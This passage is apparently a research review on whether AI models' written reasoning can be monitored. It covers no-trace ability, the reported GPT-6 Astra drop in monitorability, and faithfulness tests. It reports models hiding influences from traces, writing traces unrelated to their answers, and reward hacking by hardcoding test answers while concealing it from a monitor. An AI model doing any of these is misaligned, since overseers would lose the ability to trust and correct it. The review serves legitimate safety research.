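For example, suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups repeatedly. A model can track the ball through any number of swaps if it writes down the ball's position after each one, but if it has to answer immediately, it will fail once there are enough swaps, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits. The theory doesn't determine how many swaps are enough for a particular network, which may have plenty of layers for ten.

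The number of steps a person would take is also a poor guide to how many a network needs. A person might work through the shop problem day by day, but the formula 40 + 40/2ⁿ gives the stock after the nth delivery in a few operations. A model can therefore write a long trace for a problem it could have solved in one pass.

A looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth Transformer, runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. For example, a 60-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers four times stores the weights of only 60 layers, but each token passes through 20 + 80 + 20 = 120. This doubles the limit on dependent steps, whether the model answers directly or writes first. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a network can follow the ball without writing anything if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of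 the input's length. Loops can therefore replace part of a written trace, and readers can't see the steps computed in them.

### Measuring ability without a trace

To measure what a reasoning model can solve without writing anything down, researchers have to stop it from reasoning in text and check that it produced no such reasoning. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a team set OpenAI's model to low reasoning effort and used a system prompt that asked for answers from recall. In one experiment, none of the roughly 71,000 samples contained hidden reasoning tokens. On 31 of the 37 benchmarks, the answer was a single token, which left no room for intermediate steps. These results are a cleaner test than those from the other six benchmarks, which required longer outputs such as programs, because a model can use the first half of a program to work out the second.

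To compare models, the team expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model gets right half the time. They fitted a curve to success rates across tasks of different lengths, after correcting for lucky guesses. It has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Astra's single-token answers, the best fit was h = 150 minutes and s = 0.276.

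This fit isn't believable. The curve is so flat that it puts success at 80% on one-minute tasks and still at 27% on tasks that take a person 96 hours. It is this flat because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it fails. The team added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra scored close to the maximum gave 9.2 minutes instead.

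A reader objected that Astra might well solve more than half of new two-to-four-hour tasks. The reader would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The team replied that there are surely longer versions of puzzles Astra already does badly on. That is true, but it doesn't show that Astra would score zero on every kind of long task. The lower end of the range has better support than the upper end, which depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks.

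The results for separate tasks are easier to interpret:

| Task, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 3% | 15% |

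Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen and 17 seconds on the Tower of London, but 2.6 hours on judging from an agent's actions whether it was misbehaving. A single figure for what a model can do without written reasoning would not show these differences. A model can also fail at an easy task. According to a comment on the LessWrong version of an earlier post about the same benchmarks, GPT-5.5 without a reasoning trace couldn't reliably count down while replacing the multiples of 7 with another word.

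### A trend that sped up

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a no-trace horizon of 3.5 minutes on easy competition mathematics, measured by how long the problems take people, and that the horizon was doubling every nine months. The estimate is weakened by its use of human times that came from Opus itself.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the time horizon without written reasoning doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Earlier work by Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon on software tasks with written reasoning had been doubling every 182 days. Redwood attributes the difference to progress since GPT-4 coming mostly from written reasoning and less from what models do in one pass. It also acknowledges that some of its questions test factual recall, so the results don't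 measure only reasoning.

Using data up to April 2026, the team behind the benchmarks predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, which came out in September 2026, at "probably around 15-40 mins". Its estimate of 18.7 minutes is about 2.6 doublings above GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. This comparison is rough, because GPT-5.5's interval runs from 50 seconds to an hour and the Astra figure includes the imaginary benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately estimated 30 minutes for Astra on mathematics, but warned that this could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

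### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

A model that can do more without a trace has less need to write one. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026), OpenAI measured monitorability with the test suite from Guan and colleagues, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor saw only the trace, only the actions and final outputs, or all of these.

When the monitor saw only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. It also did worse on Astra when it saw everything. Most of the drop in trace-only monitorability came from Astra writing shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. More of Astra's traces were also empty or nearly empty. On three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. The drop still matters because an overseer has to work with the traces Astra actually writes.

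On two other tests, the gap remained even for long traces. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace appeared unrelated to it.

Monitoring improved when the monitor saw only actions and final outputs. On the patient-opinion test and one other, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. OpenAI considers this a real gain in faithfulness, but attributes some of the other gains to flaws in the tests or the monitor.

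OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its trace should look like. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol named William Clark in their traces. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. This example shows that a trace can have no connection to the answer that follows it. It doesn't show that Astra can hide a long calculation, because the question only requires recalling a fact.

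OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need no trace. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, rejects this inference. It points out that someone plotting a revolution can still use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they write down only train times and the price of eggs. The objection is a good one because a trace can help with the innocent parts of a task while the part that matters stays within a single forward pass, as the patient's age did in the example from Bürger and colleagues.

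### The dispute over the cause

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that if the report is true, OpenAI seems to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to assess and report monitorability.

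According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki did not mention loops in his own statement. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Claims about the architecture still rest on press reports. A few days after the release, Raschka (2026) treated it as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

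If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can do at most about twice as many dependent steps as GPT-4 before it writes a word. Even a short trace of ten tokens gives a much larger increase, because it multiplies the number of steps by ten. The doubling could still matter a great deal for direct answers, because nobody knows how a model's time horizon depends on its depth.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three other reasons why OpenAI is less able to rely on reasoning traces. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has also made them "much smarter" even when they write no reasoning.

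*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general improvement can't account for the whole drop, because the drop was larger than the trend and, as far as its author could tell, nobody had predicted it. It also notes that earlier OpenAI research found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, while Astra's controllability rose during that training. These are good reasons to suspect that something else changed, but they don't show that the loops were the cause. A change in training data or methods could have had the same effect.

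### What makes models better without a trace

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability: the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and controllability.

Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without a written trace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to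 monitor through their traces as they scale up.

These findings support Pachocki's point about pretraining. They also show that architecture can matter, as the critics had said, but they don't show how much it contributed in Astra.

A link between perplexity and direct answers makes sense because pretraining texts contain many questions followed immediately by answers. A model can predict such an answer well only if it can work it out or recall it within a forward pass. In December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that base models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without written reasoning after further training, and called on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The evidence is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer,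 so other improvements may explain part of the relationship. That matters little to an overseer if lower perplexity and those improvements continue to occur together.

The trend also appears outside OpenAI's measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

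### Which problems show that a trace was needed

Suppose a model tries each of 100 competition problems with numerical answers ten times directly and ten times with a trace. It scores 64% directly and 93% with a trace. The 29-point gap doesn't mean it needed the trace on 29 problems. The invented results below would produce these scores.

| Problems | Right directly | Right with a trace | Does this support a claim that the trace was needed? |
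|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No. The model may use the trace, but it can manage without it. |
| 26 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Yes, subject to the checks below. |
| 12 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Only for reliability. Any one correct answer might have come without it. |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No. Writing made the result worse. |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No. The trace didn't help. |

Only 26 problems are good candidates. With a single attempt each way, about six of the 12 unreliable problems would have looked the same. Even ten failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

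The next check is whether the model needed written steps or only more room to compute. In the Astra experiments, the team added meaningless counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the end of the prompt. With 500 of these filler tokens, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points. The network processes the whole prompt in parallel, so the gain came from extra parallel computation, not from more dependent steps. If filler lets the model solve 8 of the 26 problems, its trace wasn't necessary for those 8, and 18 remain.

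The instructions themselves may also cause a model to fail. On a test that asks for numerical answers about strategic scheming, adding ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14.2 points, so the format of a prompt alone can have a large effect. Researchers should therefore try several ways of asking for a direct answer before concluding that the model can't give one.

The classification also goes out of date as models improve. When a newer model can solve more of the 26 problems directly, those problems move to the first row, and the finding that an older model needed its trace to solve them doesn't apply to the newer one. Even on the 18 problems that pass every check, the model may have needed only a small part of what it wrote. Its answer could depend on only three intermediate numbers in a page of explanation.

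## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

To find out which written steps an answer depends on, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes too.

### Six ways to change a trace

Each test starts with a trace the model wrote. The researcher edits it, puts it back after the question as if the model had written it that way, and collects a new answer. The table uses the shop problem, with the trace "Half of 80 is 40, plus 20 is 60. Half of 60 is 30, plus 20 is 50. Half of 50 is 25, plus 20 is 45."

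| Test | Edit | Result that counts as dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keep only the first day and ask for the answer at once | The model no longer answers 45 |
| Deletion | Remove the second day and keep the others | The model no longer answers 45 |
| Corruption | Change "plus 20 is 50" to "plus 20 is 70", cut the rest and let the model continue | The model answers 55, which is where the error leads |
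| Paraphrase | Reword every step but keep its meaning | Accuracy falls, so the model depends on the exact wording |
| Filler | Replace the trace with dots | Accuracy falls to the level of direct answers, so the model needed the words and not just more tokens |
| Injection | Add a foreign thought, such as "I should avoid odd numbers" | The answer follows the thought |

A model that samples its words at random will sometimes change its answer without any edit, so each test also needs a control run with the unedited trace. The researcher must also decide whether the model answers right after the edit or keeps reasoning. If it keeps reasoning, it can correct for the edit, which makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret.

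### The 2023 experiments

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) brought together the truncation, corruption, paraphrase and filler tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences.

The truncation test cuts each trace off after each sentence in turn and checks whether the model gives the same answer as with the full trace. The summary score is roughly the share of cut traces that lead to a different answer, averaged over the cutting points. The corruption test has a similar score.

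| Questions | Truncation score | Corruption score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA, yet answers depended on the trace more there than on any other dataset except AQuA. On HellaSwag, the trace made the answers worse. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on its trace.

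In the corruption test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

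Paraphrasing the written reasoning barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against the wording carrying hidden information. Filler text did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning did not come from the extra tokens alone. The filler result no longer holds for every model, since GPT-6 Astra did better at competition mathematics when its prompt included meaningless counting.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. The larger model could more often answer without a trace, which fits OpenAI's later finding that better pretraining improves direct answers. The researchers measured reliance on the trace, though they described the result as a decline in faithfulness. They acknowledged that they had no independent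 record of the model's process to compare with the trace.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A changed answer is a crude signal, and later researchers have looked for finer ones. Jia and colleagues turn sufficiency and necessity into separate measurements. For sufficiency (whether the trace contains what the answer needs), they give the trace C to another model, q, and calculate how uncertain q remains about the answer A:

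sufficiency measure = H_q(A | C) = −Σ q(A | C) log q(A | C), averaged over traces

Lower entropy is better. The entropy is zero if q assigns all its probability to 45, and one bit if it splits its probability equally between 45 and 20. The test uses a second model because the model that wrote the trace might be able to produce the answer without it.

For necessity (whether the model uses the trace), one measure compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the trace, where P is the prompt:

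KL necessity = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

The divergence D_KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A second measure uses gradients. Let gₜ be how strongly a tiny change to the representation of token t would affect the model's loss on its answer. Then:

gradient necessity = (sum of gₜ over the trace) / (sum of gₜ over the prompt, trace and answer)

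Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, using science questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Qwen scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures but less faithful on KL necessity, so the researchers relied mainly on gradients afterwards.

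This is weak support for that choice. With only two models, a meaningless measure would produce the expected order half the time. Also, acknowledging a hint is evidence that the trace is complete, not that it is necessary. A model could mention every influence and still be able to answer without its trace, so KL necessity may have been right.

### Normalized Logit Difference Decay

An edit can make a model much less confident without changing its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). A logit is the score that a network gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The first step is to calculate the lead of the correct answer:

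LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S

S is the average spread of the model's logits. NLDD is the percentage of this lead that the model loses when one step is wrong:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

Suppose S is 2 and, with the original trace, "45" has a logit of 12 and the next-highest answer has 7. LD is then (12 − 7)/2 = 2.5. After an error in the second day, the logits are 9.5 and 8.5, so LD falls to 0.5 and NLDD is 100 × (2.5 − 0.5)/2.5 = 80%. The model would still answer 45, so a test that counts changed answers would miss the effect. NLDD exceeds 100% if a wrong answer ends up with a higher logit than the right one, and it is negative if the error increases LD.

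Ye and colleagues introduced S to make different models comparable, but S cancels out. In the example, (5 − 1)/5 gives the same 80% without it. Any comparability comes from dividing by the original lead.

They tested three small models on 100 problems per task. The tasks included GSM8K and PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems with invented categories ("Every wumpus is a zumpus").

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
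|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 96.1% | 61.5% |
| PrOntoQA | 20.6% | 84.3% | −52.5% |

Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA problems right, and Ye and colleagues interpret its score of −52.5% as a sign that its traces only rationalise answers it already has. But if Gemma ignored the trace, its score would be close to zero, so the text had a large effect in an unexpected direction. The edits may be partly responsible, because they turned statements like "every wumpus is a zumpus" into "no wumpus is a zumpus", which could push a model towards "false" on questions where "false" is correct.

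The paper also reports a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through a trace, after which steps matter little and developers could cut them. Its table doesn't support such a narrow range. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak within it, and two peak at the last step. The researchers also removed everything after the corrupted step. As they acknowledge, a low score may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer.

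### Deleting one step at a time

NLDD requires logits, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a simpler test that works on any model. They delete one sentence of the reasoning and ask for the answer again, then restore that sentence before deleting the next. "Necessity" is the share of deletions that change the answer. Unlike the entropy measure above, their "sufficiency" is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer when shown alone.

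Researchers tested 16 models on up to six tasks. On 486 medical questions, deleting a step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. For one question, the model wrote 11 steps leading to a diagnosis of cholesterol embolization syndrome, in which cholesterol crystals block small blood vessels. One step noted a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. A doctor would probably consider the raised count an important clue.

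The 2% is an average over all deletions, so more than 2% of the questions could have had a step whose deletion changed the answer. If every trace had 11 steps, up to 22% of the questions could have had one such step. Even so, for most questions, no single deletion changed the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this decorative. They contrast it with OpenAI's o4-mini, where deletions changed 88% of answers on both film reviews and school mathematics, and attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. The o4-mini figures for film reviews are hard to believe. The task is to classify a review as positive or negative, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. With one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. Many of its responses to edited traces were probably missing or unreadable, and the scoring counted them as changed answers.

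The same problem affects a third category, "scaffolding", in which a model needs a trace but no particular step. The main example is Kimi-K2.5, which scored 96% in mathematics with a trace and 2% without one, although deleting a step changed only 1.4% of its answers. But Kimi also scored 3% on the film reviews when it answered directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried three other prompt formats and got 0% each time. They concluded that Kimi can't answer without reasoning, although guessing would get about half of the reviews right.

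Unreadable responses would make dependence look higher than it is, so they can't explain Claude's low figure. A better explanation comes from reviews the researchers wrote themselves. Deleting a step changed 3% of Claude's answers when one cue settled the verdict and 35% when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". Medical questions often include several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so losing one may not change the answer.

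### What an unchanged answer means

Suppose a model works out the shop's stock day by day and then confirms it with the formula 40 + 40/2³ = 45. If a researcher deletes either one of the daily steps or the formula, the model can still get 45 from the other method. Every step therefore has a measured necessity of zero, even if the model would have failed with no trace at all.

Basu and Chakraborty consider redundancy but reject it. They reason that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most one of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum, and the shop example shows that two can be enough. Deleting steps in groups would be a better test because it can remove all the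 routes at once.

A model may also recompute a deleted step. It can still read the question, and half of 60 plus 20 is easy to calculate in one forward pass. Deleting a step therefore shows whether the model can manage without it, but not whether the model used it when it was there.

The best evidence of such compensation comes from *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 256 sums of two three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the altered digit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original number about half the time.

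They then let the model continue after the edit and sorted 60 of the results by hand:

| What the model did next | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer without resolving the error | 13.3% |

Comparing only the final answers would group the first, third and fourth rows as "unchanged". But a model that corrects an error has processed the incorrect step and responded to it, so an unchanged answer in these cases is poor evidence that the model doesn't use its written steps.

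The last experiment tested whether the edit itself changes how the model works. The researchers recorded the model's attention patterns (how much weight it gives each earlier token) on 20 other sums without errors, then forced it to use those patterns on the altered traces. At the second addition, the model followed the altered digit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. With patterns recorded from traces with errors, it followed the altered digit 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention in place does not by itself explain the rise.

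This suggests that the model normally uses the step but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. An error in one step thus changes how much the model relies on the others. The result comes from one simple task, and forced attention is an unnatural condition, but it shows that a corruption test can greatly underestimate dependence even when the edit changes only a single digit.

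Larger edits are more likely to produce text that the model would never write. Ye and colleagues tried to limit this by discarding altered traces to which the model assigned much lower probability than the originals. This removes clumsy edits, but a wrong digit in a sum can pass the filter and still change how the model processes the trace.

### Injecting a thought

Researchers can also add thoughts without mistakes to a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, almost always appeared in the answer. They then started the model's trace with a reason to leave that item out. For Einstein, the extreme reason was that he is human and "I hate human", and the plausible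 one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

The researchers collected 100 responses for each combination of model, question and condition, for a total of 45,000, of which 30,000 had an injected thought. They then asked why the item was missing and counted how often the model acknowledged the injected reason.

| Model | Injected thought | Lists that still included the item | Reason acknowledged |
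|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an injected thought, the item appeared in over 99% of lists, so the text in the trace affected the answers. However, the injected thought was effectively an order about what to write ("NO Einstein"). Following it shows that a model acts on a conclusion in its trace, but not that it uses the ordinary steps leading to one.

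The models' explanations mostly left out the extreme reason and gave others instead, such as including a range of fields. Results for the plausible reason were much more mixed. The acknowledgement rates in the table are probably too low, because the researchers asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 responses, including those where the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain. If every acknowledgement by DeepSeek-R1 came from a list that lacked the item, its rate for plausible thoughts would be about 63% (35.3 out of 56.4). The same correction raises its rate for extreme thoughts to only 7%.

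*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) edits the model's internal state rather than its trace. A user asks for a haiku on one topic, and the edit substitutes another, such as a quark or a semiconductor. When the researchers had six reasoning models quote the request back, the edit changed the topic they quoted in all six. A trace written after such an edit can follow logically from a request the user never made.

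### Training the answer to depend on the trace

Developers could also try to make a model's answer depend more on its written steps. Basu and Chakraborty reward a model when deleting a random step changes its answer. In a trial on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 problems, this gave an average reward of −0.14, compared with −0.34 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The two methods used different rewards, so these numbers don't show whether accuracy suffered. Another risk is that a model that checks its work by a second route would receive less reward than one whose answer changes after a single deletion.

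Jia and colleagues keep the ordinary reward for correct answers and change how the model learns from it. In their most successful method, only the network's computation at the trace's tokens directly shapes the weight update. This makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. On competition-style mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way was as accurate as one trained normally, and its answers were more sensitive to its trace. It followed wrong hints about as often as the normally trained model, but its traces showed more reliably that it had done so.

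On a task of repairing faulty programs, the method didn't stop the models from learning to cheat by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. Only about 32% of their programs passed the hidden tests, whichever training method the researchers used. With this method, though, the traces revealed the cheating more often.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for being informative about what follows. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z, each followed by an output o. The reward for the i-th pair is

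rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The formula estimates the mutual information between the trace and the output, which is how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does.

Suppose one trace for the shop problem leads to 45 and another to 20. The output "45", treated as a single token, has a probability of 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second, for an average of 0.5. The reward for the first trace is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both traces lead to 45 with a probability of 0.9, the reward is log(0.9/0.9) = 0, even if the model couldn't have solved the problem without a trace. The reward therefore depends on differences between traces, and it provides little training signal when they all lead to the same output.

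A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code between its traces and outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model's outputs for a given trace may drift from the original model's. They also focus training on the least informative traces.

One test started from a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The "limit" column refers to the restriction on drift.

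| | Before | After, with the limit | After, without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Programs that are correct | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The full method made the model more accurate, but earlier training had damaged the model it started from. In a separate experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which made the traces less monitorable. On a set of difficult science questions, the new training then recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. Performance on general-knowledge questions and competition mathematics stayed the same or improved.

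Better monitoring doesn't prove that answers depend more on the trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer to the trace. Anwar and colleagues therefore measured dependence separately, by having the model continue from increasingly long beginnings of a trace and looking for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before any shortening or new training, only 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on the science questions had such a passage. The new training raised this share to between 43.4% and 45.5%, and in the model with shortened traces, from 37.4% to between 40.9% and 41.9%. These gains are small compared with their margins of error.

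Truncation tests gave clearer results on two other tasks, the programming experiment and one in which a customer-service model had learned to hide product defects. In both, the trace's influence on the output increased. It did not increase on three sets of harmful requests, although monitors became better at predicting whether the model would respond safely. On those requests, the training had reduced the number of cases in which an unfinished trace contained a plan to help but the model's answer did not carry it out.

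## Testing whether the trace leaves out what moved the answer

Editing a trace can show whether the answer depends on the written steps, but it can't reveal an influence that the trace never mentions. To find omissions, researchers introduce an influence themselves, so they know that a complete trace would mention it.

### How a hint test works

Suppose a model picks B on a question with four options. The researcher asks again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now picks C, the cue probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the professor. The mention rate is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the cue. The researcher excludes answers that didn't switch, because the cue may not have affected them.

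Some answers would have switched anyway, through random sampling or because any change to a prompt can tip a close decision. The traces for these answers have no influence to report, so counting them makes the mention rate too low. Switches to options that the cue did not suggest give an estimate of how often this happens. With k options, there are k − 2 of these, since one option was the model's first choice and another is the hinted one. If s answers switch to the hinted option, o switch to the others, and m of the s traces mention the cue, then

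corrected mention rate = m / (s − o/(k − 2))

These invented results are for 1,000 questions with four options:

| | Strong cue | Weak cue |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted option (s) | 300 | 40 |
| Switches to the two other options (o) | 60 | 60 |
| Switches to the hinted option expected by chance | 30 | 30 |
| Switches caused by the cue | 270 | 10 |
| Traces that mention the cue (m) | 120 | 5 |
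| Mention rate | 40% | 12.5% |
| Corrected mention rate | 44% | 50% |

The correction barely changes the rate for the strong cue. It quadruples the rate for the weak cue, but that corrected rate depends on only about ten answers. The formula also assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options and that models never mention a cue they ignored. Asking each question several times without the cue would measure chance switching more directly.

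### The first results

The test goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The summary also reports that the traces contained arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

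A model might respond to a pattern like this without being able to report it. A sentence in the prompt is easier to mention, and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used mostly cues of that kind to test two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

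The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often traces mentioned the hint, but the gains then levelled off. *Lie to Me* reports that, in another experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

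Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

### What counts as a mention

*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint produced 10,276 switched answers. The study measured mentions of the hint in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Separately, software searched the traces for telling words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the traces without a match.

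| Model | Keywords, then panel | Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
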